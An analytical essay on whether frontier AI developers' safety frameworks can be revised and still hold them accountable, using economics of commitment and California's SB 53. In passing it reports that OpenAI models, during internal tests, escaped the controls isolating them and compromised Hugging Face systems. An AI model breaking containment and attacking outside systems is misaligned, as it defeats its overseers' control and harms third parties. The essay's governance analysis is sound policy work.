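# Can frontier AI safety frameworks be revised and still hold their authors to account?

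## What is a safety framework, and what counts as revising one?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for finding and managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The developer names the dangerous abilities it is watching for, explains how it tests for them, and promises certain protections if a model turns out to have them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

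Safety frameworks change often. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first version took effect in September 2023 and the ninth, version 3.4, in July 2026. Some of the changes in between settled an ambiguity and others removed a promise, so we need terms to tell them apart.

### One threat, from threshold to safeguard

Frameworks apply to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) agreed to define these as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, so the models a framework covers can change even when nobody edits the text.

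Biological weapons appear in eleven of the twelve frameworks compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The exception is the framework of Cohere, a Canadian company. The fear is that patient, expert advice from a model could help someone with modest training complete steps at which they would otherwise fail.

A capability threshold describes the level of ability at which the developer has to act. Anthropic's current threshold for biological weapons covers systems that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Changing who receives the help, how much they receive or what it is for would change the threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety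 Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry's association, separates capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which put a number on the likelihood or severity of harm. Ability is easier to test than the probability of an attack that nobody has yet carried out. But ability is only a proxy for risk, so a developer that wants to move a threshold can always argue that the link between the two has changed.

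The developer runs capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. METR describes several methods. Biologists may write questions and compare the model's long answers with those of experts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to a model helps novices with a task. It also tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open set of biology questions. None of these methods measures the threshold directly, because that would require asking novices to build a weapon. Someone therefore has to judge whether the results show that the model has reached the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory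 Group makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk. For its biological threshold Anthropic promises to keep at least the set of protections it labels ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for the part of this set that guards against misuse, and it had four layers:

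- controls on who may use the model with which restrictions;
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan questions and answers as they pass and can block them;
- slower monitoring of the same traffic for anything the classifiers missed;
- a procedure for patching jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round the restrictions.

Security controls protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without any classifier. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company ran such bounties against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026 and used the results as the benchmark for an in-house automated system that searches for jailbreaks.

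Put the threshold and the safeguard together and the result is an if-then commitment: if a model can give novices this much help, then these protections must be in place. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) the company summed up its whole policy this way, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The "then" can also be a stop. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a higher biological threshold, Critical, for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could carry out the full engineering of one without human intervention. At that point OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. (OpenAI was rewriting this framework by August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after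 the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

Models do reach these levels. In the September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated its model Astra as the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### From one company to a dozen

METR put forward the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. Governments took it up the following spring. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Each company was to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and to explain what the company would do on reaching them.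 "In the extreme", the signatories would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

The same text allows for revision. Because the science is still developing, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", on the sole condition that the companies publish updates with their reasons. The signatories did not rule out changes in any direction or give anyone outside the company a say over them.

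Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counted at least twelve, and found that the number had more than doubled within the year. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had yet to publish the framework they had promised, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI.

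METR also checked which elements the twelve frameworks had in common. Nine set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. All twelve included provisions for amending the framework.

### The parts that can change

A revision can change a framework's threshold, which is the part people quote, and even a small edit can change what the threshold measures. OpenAI's lower biological threshold, High, counts only the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI changed the year to 2026, each new model would have to beat the models already on the market. A long series of small improvements might then never cross the threshold, although a novice could do far more with the last model than with the first. Changing that one number would replace a measure of total help with one of marginal risk, the risk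 a model adds to what rival models and other sources already create.

A developer can change the test without changing the threshold, by writing harder questions, choosing a different comparison group or raising the score that counts as worrying. Since October 2024 Anthropic's policy has not specified its evaluations, because the company says the best tests change too often, so a new test may not appear in the change log. A framework may define the required safeguard as a list of controls or as a standard of performance. Dropping a control from a list is visible, but under a standard the developer can swap one control for another and argue that the protection is as good. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to change the specifics of its biological safeguards so long as they remain "equally or more robust".

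A framework also has a timetable and a scope. The timetable covers how often the developer tests and reports, and how soon a safeguard has to be ready. Anthropic, for example, publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the overall risk from its models, every three to six months. The scope is the set of models and dangers the framework covers. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not. A developer can add or drop a danger without changing the thresholds for the others. The scope also determines whether the framework covers models that only the company's own staff use, which is important if a dangerous ability appears months before release.

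An escape clause lets a developer depart from a commitment under stated conditions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe one in a footnote to earlier versions of the policy, under which Anthropic might lower its protections if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Such a clause allows the developer to do less without revising the framework. Widening the clause therefore loosens every commitment it covers, even if the wording of those commitments stays the same.

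The last part is the amendment procedure, which governs changes to all the other parts. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing the board. The company has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences. Magic, a small developer of coding models, requires board approval with input from outside security and safety advisers. Naver, the South Korean internet company, promises only to keep its framework up to date.

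### Four kinds of revision

A revision is any change to one of these parts. Its effect on the developer's duty is what matters for accountability. Suppose a developer has promised to install a weapons filter before it releases any model that could help a novice make a known pathogen. The four examples below are amendments to that promise.

| Kind of revision | Effect on the duty | Invented example |
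|---|---|---|
| Tightening | The developer must do more, or do it sooner | The filter must be ready before the company's own staff use the model |
| Loosening | The developer may do less, or do it later | The filter is necessary only if rival models offer less help |
| Clarifying | The duty stays the same, with less room for doubt | "Release" includes sales to business customers, as everyone had assumed |
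| Restructuring | The duty changes form, so that old and new do not line up | In place of the filter, the developer must publish an argument that novices cannot misuse the model |

A revision loosens a framework where it allows conduct that the old version prohibited, and tightens it where it prohibits conduct that the old version allowed. A pure clarification does neither, at least on the reading that people already shared. A restructuring often does both. Sometimes we can't tell whether a revision loosens or tightens a framework, because compliance depends on a published argument and nobody can say in advance how good that argument will have to be.

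The label a company gives its revision does not settle what kind of revision it is. "Clarification" is the most tempting label to misuse, because where the old text was vague, whoever decides what it meant also decides what the company must do. A single edit can also raise a threshold in one respect and lower it in another. In February 2026, the threshold for novel weapons in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. By July it covered models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce world-leading experts, on weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The edit raises the threshold because replacing an expert is harder than helping a team, but it also lowers the threshold because a weapon comparable to COVID-19 is easier to make than one far worse. Anthropic's stated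 purpose was to track the threat better, and that may well be right, but we cannot tell from it whether the company now has to act earlier or later than before.

### Accountable to whom?

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than some uses of the word, which mean little more than good intentions. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a damaged reputation. Openness alone does not meet this definition, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it.

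The Seoul commitments fall short of this definition, although one of their three headings is that organisations "are accountable" for developing AI safely. Under that heading, the companies promise to keep their other commitments and to maintain *internal* accountability frameworks. Elsewhere they agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in judging the risks. So there is an actor with some duty to explain, but each company decides what the forum is.

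A company's board, an external reviewer, a regulator or the press could fill the role. Each would need a standard to judge against. Unlike a court, which applies a statute that the defendant did not write, a reviewer of a safety framework applies the developer's own text, in whatever version is then in force. Anthropic, for instance, commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Such a review can catch a missed step, but if the board had properly removed that step the month before, omitting it would not breach the policy.

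Other forums can examine the amendment itself. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts". It could pass judgement and embarrass the companies, but it could not make them answer its questions or restore the old text. Which of Bovens's elements remain when the actor can rewrite the standard by which others judge it?

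## Why can the rules not be written once and left alone?

Forbidding revision would be the simplest way to stop a developer from rewriting the standard it is judged against, but the company or legislature that wrote the framework would be setting rules for models it had never seen. Anthropic recalled in February 2026 that when it wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions on their own. A rule from 2023 about which questions a chatbot may answer would not cover a model that breaks into another company's computers.

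A fixed rule can also fail when the danger stays the same, and biological weapons give the clearest example.

### Tests that every model passes

A test of biological knowledge is most useful while models fail it. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing a virus cannot coach a novice through the work, so its developer can argue with some confidence that the risk is low. Once models start to pass, the developer can no longer make that argument, but a pass doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Someone who follows correct advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which a written test measures.

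Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity", and by February 2026 its models were in it. They passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily. To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do practical laboratory work. The results were also ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

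Harder tests restore the contrast for a while, but they cost more and more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives some figures. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. Evaluators now want tasks that take a skilled person 32 hours, and they need people to attempt them as a baseline for the models. Two attempts at each of fifty tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Evaluators can't yet rely on models to write them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

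### Tenfold between yearly reviews

METR tracks the pace of AI progress using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

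Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, while Anthropic's Risk Reports come out more often. If the trend holds, this is how far the horizon moves in between:

| Time between reviews | Example | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Anthropic's Risk Reports at their most frequent | 1.8 times |
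| 6 months | Anthropic's Risk Reports at their least frequent | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | California's compulsory framework review | 10 times |

A developer might judge its safeguards adequate for a model that can do a day's work unaided. By the next compulsory review, it could have a model that can do two weeks' work. Developers can act sooner, and Anthropic has revised its policy more often than once a year.

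These figures don't measure danger. METR's trend comes mainly from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. Their ability to help with a biological weapon may improve faster or slower than their ability to help with software, so a yearly review could be far too slow for one threat and adequate for another.

The pace of AI progress can also change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI released for thirteen of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before it is trained to be an assistant, so lower is better. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The figures come from one company and a test set drawn from its own code, and nobody knows how much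 dangerous ability a given fall in loss brings. Still, anyone who used the older trend in 2025 to decide how often to review a rule would probably have scheduled reviews too far apart.

### Frontier models below the frontier line

Lawmakers who cannot measure danger directly may use something easier to measure, as California's legislators did with computing power. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. The legislators wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, according to the findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Computing power suited that purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins and so knows early whether the law will apply.

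Fourteen months after the law passed, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

Whether those models fall outside the law depends on which stages of training are counted. A developer first pretrains a model on a vast body of text. It then adjusts the model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the developer's system rewards good results. SB 53 counts all of these stages, along with any other material modification, so many of the models could still have crossed the state's threshold if Kaplan's figure had covered only pretraining. The figure seems to cover the later stages as well. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post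 (backslashN, 2026), reported a clarification to that effect, linking to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. On that count, most of the Claude models of 2026 are not frontier models under California law.

If a developer makes a new model by training an old one further, SB 53 adds the old model's operations to the total. The statements that backslashN relays do not show whether Anthropic counted the same way, and they do not identify the models. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who replied to the post, guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the threshold and that the more powerful Mythos and Fable models were above it.

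The law would still cover Anthropic as a company if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but its models below the threshold would face fewer requirements. Its legally required framework has to cover only frontier models, and only those models need a transparency report before release. If a model below the threshold caused a serious incident, Anthropic would be "encouraged, but not required" to report it to the state.

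The line went stale because developers learned to get more from the same computing power. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. California's legislators had expected some drift, and state officials must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027. (An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change part of the law's scope by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).)

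Choosing another proxy would not solve the problem. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. Loss alone does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would have treated them the same. It would also have encouraged developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, a drawback that Anthropic has raised. A proxy can therefore become outdated faster once a rule depends on it.

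Some of the gaps in SB 53 date from its drafting. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that, during internal security tests, the company's models got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the incidents that a developer must report involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. Legislators had narrowed some of those categories to cases of actual harm to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A broader definition in 2025 might have covered the breach without any later revision.

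### The price of declaring a threshold

A fixed duty can also distort the evidence it depends on. Suppose a framework obliges a developer to stop training once a model crosses a capability threshold, and test results put the chance that it has crossed at somewhere between 40 and 70 per cent. If the duty were only to add a cheap filter, the executives would probably declare the threshold crossed and add it. But a halt might let rivals overtake them, so they have a reason to commission another trial first. They can delay without lying, by asking for stronger proof than they would have wanted before adding a filter, and when the results are this ambiguous that request will usually sound reasonable.

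The executives who make the declaration are also responsible for the company's commercial success, so they may have a reason to delay it. A delay would be hard to challenge legally. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption would often cover a company's statement that it does not yet know whether the model has crossed the threshold.

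A developer can also weaken the "then" half of an if-then commitment by setting an undemanding safeguard. In 2023 Anthropic left the safeguards for its higher levels, ASL-4 and above, largely undefined. In 2026 it acknowledged that it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which it instead restructured, removing its commitment to pause.

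The argument so far rests on incentives, and some of what developers have done counts against it. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI put Astra in its highest category for cybersecurity. But Anthropic also describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, so its example is weak evidence of what a developer would do if declaring a threshold crossed meant a long halt. Requiring less of developers after such a declaration would make it easier for them to be honest, but it would also make the declaration less worthwhile, because less would happen as a result.

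### Uncertainty can also argue for a stricter rule

This does not settle whether rules should become stricter or looser. If nobody can show that a model is safe, one sensible response is a fixed rule that treats it as dangerous. Regulators could require biological safeguards on every new model from a large developer, whatever the tests found. Developers would then have no threshold to argue over and nothing to gain by withholding a declaration. Anthropic's precaution in 2025 followed similar reasoning.

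Legislators could also have used company size instead of a compute threshold in SB 53, which already singles out frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If the law had covered every model from companies of that size, Claude models could not have fallen outside it because better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train them. But those companies would have had to do needless work on harmless models, and the law would have missed a small company with a dangerous model.

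A crude number can also be harder to game than a sophisticated argument. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that developers could game a limit on loss. But they consider the limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe), because the limit at least involves a concrete measurement. They would support the limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing development.

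California is moving towards firmer duties. In November 2026 the Governor released recommendations that the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, order shutdowns in an emergency and be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These measures would take decisions away from the companies, but the state would still have to revise its standards to keep them up to date.

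A strict rule can also target the wrong thing. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. Even the strictest rule for the chatbots of 2023 could have failed to cover the agents of 2026. That is a good reason to allow revision, though it does not show that whoever revises the rules can be trusted.

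Anthropic introduced its restructured policy by saying that it had "learned a great deal" from the earlier versions. That may well be true, but a company that only wanted to drop an expensive duty would say the same, so it makes more sense to look at the specific reasons. Anthropic gave three: the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. Only the first is something Anthropic learned about measuring risk, and on its own it is a reason for caution. The other two concern cost and what others were willing to do.

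The third reason is the strongest. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible". No company can keep a promise to do the impossible. But Anthropic's promise had been conditional, so if the safeguards were impossible, it could still have kept its word by not building the models.

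## When is a promise credible if its author can rewrite it?

A promise to stop, such as Anthropic's, is easy to make but may be very hard to keep when it falls due. Economists have studied such promises since the 1970s, largely because governments promise low inflation and later find reasons to allow more of it.

### A good plan that stops being good

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can want to break a promise even if it is far-sighted and wants exactly what the public wants. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If the government announced that it would never pay for dams there, and people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But once houses are standing, protecting them is worth the expense, so the government would build the dams after all. People can foresee this, so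 they build the houses. Economists call the announced plan time-inconsistent because it was the best plan when announced but not when the time came to carry it out.

Kydland and Prescott compare the best plan with a "consistent" policy, under which the government does whatever is best at each date, given what has already happened and given that it will choose in the same way later. The consistent policy usually gives a worse result, because the government ignores how people's expectations of its later decisions affect what they do now. The two are the same only if people's early choices do not respond to the later decision, or if those responses do not affect the outcome. Patents are another example. Once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but a government that always did so would get fewer inventions.

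An AI company also gets much of the benefit of a promise before it has to keep it. If a company promises to halt at a dangerous threshold, engineers who worry about the risk may join it, legislators may see less need for a statute, and rivals may make promises of their own. By the time a model approaches the threshold, the company has already had these benefits, and halting would only set it back. Even if the people who wrote the promise meant it, their sincerity is weak evidence of what they or their successors will do at the threshold.

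### A way out that costs something

The political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise in 1992 and set it in a wider theory in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003). A government gives control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can still overrule the banker, but it loses an amount *c* when it does, so it overrules the banker only when it would gain more than *c*. It may therefore step in to rescue the economy from a deep recession, but it would not do so for a small boost before an election. For an AI company, revising its framework is the equivalent of overruling the banker, and *c* is whatever the company loses by revising it.

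An example shows how much depends on the size of *c*. Suppose a company promises to install a safeguard before it knows what the safeguard will cost. The cost, *x*, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. Leaving the safeguard out would do harm worth 6 to other people, which the company ignores. Just before the duty falls due, the company learns *x*. It can then comply at a cost of *x* or revise the promise at a cost of *c*, so it complies whenever *x* is below *c*.

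The chance that the company complies is *c*/10, and when it does, the safeguard costs *c*/2 on average. When it does not comply, other people suffer a harm of 6. Society's expected loss is therefore *c*²/20 + 6 × (1 − *c*/10). The formula does not count *c* itself as a loss to society, because it assumes the cost of revising is a penalty, such as a fine, that somebody else gains. The table gives the result for this harm and two others.

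| Rule | Loss if the harm is 6 | Loss if the harm is 1 | Loss if the harm is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company always complies | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The company never complies | 6.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| It can revise at a cost of 2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| It can revise at a cost of 6 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| It can revise at a cost equal to the harm | 4.2 | 0.95 | 4.95 |

If the harm is 6 and the cost of revising, *c*, is only 2, the company revises four times out of five. The expected loss is 5.0, no better than under a rigid rule. Raising *c* to 6 reduces the expected loss to 4.2, the lowest for any value of *c*, because the company then bears a cost equal to the harm and so makes the choice that society would make.

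Now suppose new research shows the harm to be only 1. If revising still costs the company 6, it will install safeguards costing as much as 5 or 6 to prevent a harm of 1. The expected loss is 2.2, when a lower cost of revising would have reduced it to 0.95. If the research instead shows the harm to be 9, a revision cost of 6 is too low, and the expected loss of 5.4 is worse than under a rule that allows no revision.

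How hard it is to revise a framework should therefore depend on the evidence about harm. The company can't be the only judge of that evidence, because its own revisions would become easier each time it lowered its estimate of the harm. The judge also needs a rule for when the evidence is unclear. One option is a penalty default, a harsh fallback that applies unless the company makes its case.

Who bears the penalty also matters. If the penalty of 6 were pure waste, society would lose a further 2.4 on average, for a total of 6.6, and would have been better off without the promise. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) reached a similar conclusion about governments that fix their exchange rate but may change it in a crisis. A penalty that falls on society as a whole will not lead them to use the escape clause well. It has to hurt only the policymaker, as would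 a pay cut that goes back into the government's budget.

Even a penalty of the right size may fail, because expecting a revision can help bring it about. In Obstfeld's model, workers who expect a devaluation ask for higher wages, which reduces employment and gives the government more reason to devalue. Something similar could happen between AI companies. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 5 if its rivals hold back and 8 if they race, and the penalty for revising it is 6. If rivals expect the company to keep its promise, they hold back and it complies, but if they expect it to give way, they race and it revises. Outsiders therefore could not predict the result from the penalty alone.

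Lohmann's model also implies that a safeguard is hard to judge by its record. The central banker knows when the government is ready to overrule and bends policy in its favour just enough to prevent it, so the government never overrules the banker. A company's safety officer might do the same with the board. If so, the company could have no recorded overrides even though the officer gives way whenever the stakes are high.

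### Floors for claims that nobody can check

Often only the company has the evidence a judge would need, such as how long a safeguard would take to build and how much revenue a delay would cost. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005) worked out how to handle claims that nobody else can verify. Their main case is a person who wants to be free to spend more in times of real need but expects to be tempted to overspend. They found that the best plan for that person always includes a minimum level of saving.

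The same reasoning applies to a company that divides its effort between speed and safety. Let θ be the company's true need for speed in a given year, which only the company knows. The public wants it to give speed a weight of θ and safety a weight of 1. The company also gives speed a weight of θ, but it gives safety a weight of β, which is less than 1. Only the ratio between the weights affects its choice, so it behaves as a public-spirited company would if its need for speed were θ/β.

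Suppose needs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the company gives safety half its proper weight, so β is 0.5. In a year when its need is 3, the company asks for the balance that would suit a need of 6. Needs of 6 do occur, so the public can't tell whether the request is excessive. In a year when its need is 7, the company asks for the balance that would suit a need of 14, which must be excessive because needs never exceed 10. The public can therefore refuse every request that would suit a need above 10 without giving up any flexibility it could want.

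The best floor is stricter than that. According to the paper's formula, it should start to bind at the level of need where θ/β equals the average of all needs at least as great. In this example that level is about 3.3. A company with that need wants what would suit a need of 6.7, which is the average of the needs between 3.3 and 10. Whenever its need is greater than 3.3, it has to provide the same minimum of safety. The best floor for a less biased company would be lower. If the company gave safety 80 per cent of its proper weight, the floor would bind only for needs above 6.7.

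The argument rests on several assumptions:

- the company's bias runs in a known direction, towards speed;
- nobody else can observe its need;
- there is an upper limit to that need;
- the public can rule out options but can't attach fines or payments to them;
- somebody can enforce the floor.

Under these assumptions, the best plan always includes a floor. A single floor with complete freedom above it is the whole plan only if very high needs are not too much rarer than moderate ones. The even spread in the example meets this condition. When a distribution doesn't meet it, a better plan would also rule out some options above the floor.

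The floor can have an exception if somebody can check the company's claims at a reasonable price. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add an audit that reveals the truth. When the audit is cheap enough, the best rule lets the agent choose freely within a limit. An agent that finds the limit too tight can ask for an audit and then gets whatever the evidence justifies. Auditing every case is never the best rule, however cheap audits are. If audits are more expensive, it may be better to audit only intermediate claims, but the rule-maker must then stick to decisions that look wrong after the audit.

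Halac and Yared point to Germany's limit on government borrowing as a real case. Until 2010 the government could exceed the limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could mean many things. Since then the exception has covered natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control. Parliament has to approve its use and a plan to pay off the excess. A safety framework could work similarly if an outside body had to approve each exception and the company had to say when it would restore the safeguard.

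### Who can make a revision costly?

In Lohmann's theory, breaking a promise harms whoever made it when an audience can notice the breach and punish it. Voters can remove a government, but they give little attention to its reasons and may punish a justified change as harshly as an unjustified one. Experts can tell a good excuse from a bad one but have less power. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973. It regularly missed the target, but it explained why to the specialists who followed the bank, and its reputation did not suffer.

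Some of the experts who read safety frameworks most closely have been willing to excuse a revision. Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. They became more positive after studying the new reports the company had promised, though they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the company for giving up hard commitments but thought it better to break them officially than silently. This leniency may have been right, but it also makes it easier for developers to revise their frameworks.

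An audience also has to agree on what the promise was. Lohmann compares a couple who discuss marriage in a restaurant with a couple who say their vows in church. The first couple can easily disagree later about what they promised, because they had no witnesses. Anthropic's policy was public, but its readers still disagreed about what it promised. One commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had not described the company's commitments as conditional on what its competitors did. If readers understood a promise differently, the company can tell some of them that it has not broken the promise.

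Reputation is also a weak penalty because companies share it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, could devastate the whole industry. A company that weakens a safeguard keeps all the savings, while its competitors bear part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

Employees can punish a company for revising its framework by objecting or resigning. They may know the evidence better than any outsider, so they could punish a bad revision and accept a good one. But many have a financial interest in the company's success. And if the people who build the safeguards resign, that harms the public as well as the company.

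A contract could bind a company more firmly. If the company promised a safeguard to its customers or investors, they could sue if it broke the promise. But they could also agree to change the contract, and the people harmed by a biological attack would not be parties to it. Those victims would have to seek damages afterwards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence that the major developers would be too poor to pay. Victims may have more trouble proving their case. According to the paper, unless liability law changes, developers are unlikely to be liable for various harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because it is so difficult to show who caused them.

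A regulator could come closest to imposing the penalty in the worked example, because it could demand the evidence before any harm occurred, set a fine to match the risk and pay the money into public funds. But it would first need those powers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that under the companies' voluntary commitments, no institution can compel a developer to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment.

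*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. This slightly overstates the case, because even a penalty of 2 makes the company in the example keep its promise when the safeguard is cheap. Pressure from staff and concern for reputation may be enough to make a company fulfil duties that cost it little. A weak penalty is least likely to be enough for the duty to halt, which could cost far more.

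A heavier penalty for revision can discourage strong promises, an effect the worked example leaves out because it takes the promise as given. According to *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992), what governments would lose by going back on a strong exchange-rate commitment is a key reason they hold back from making one. AI companies write their own frameworks, so they can hold back too. A company that expects a heavy penalty for changing a precise duty can write a vague one, or promise nothing. The penalty then protects very little, unless somebody else decides what every framework must contain.

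### How an AI company differs from a central bank

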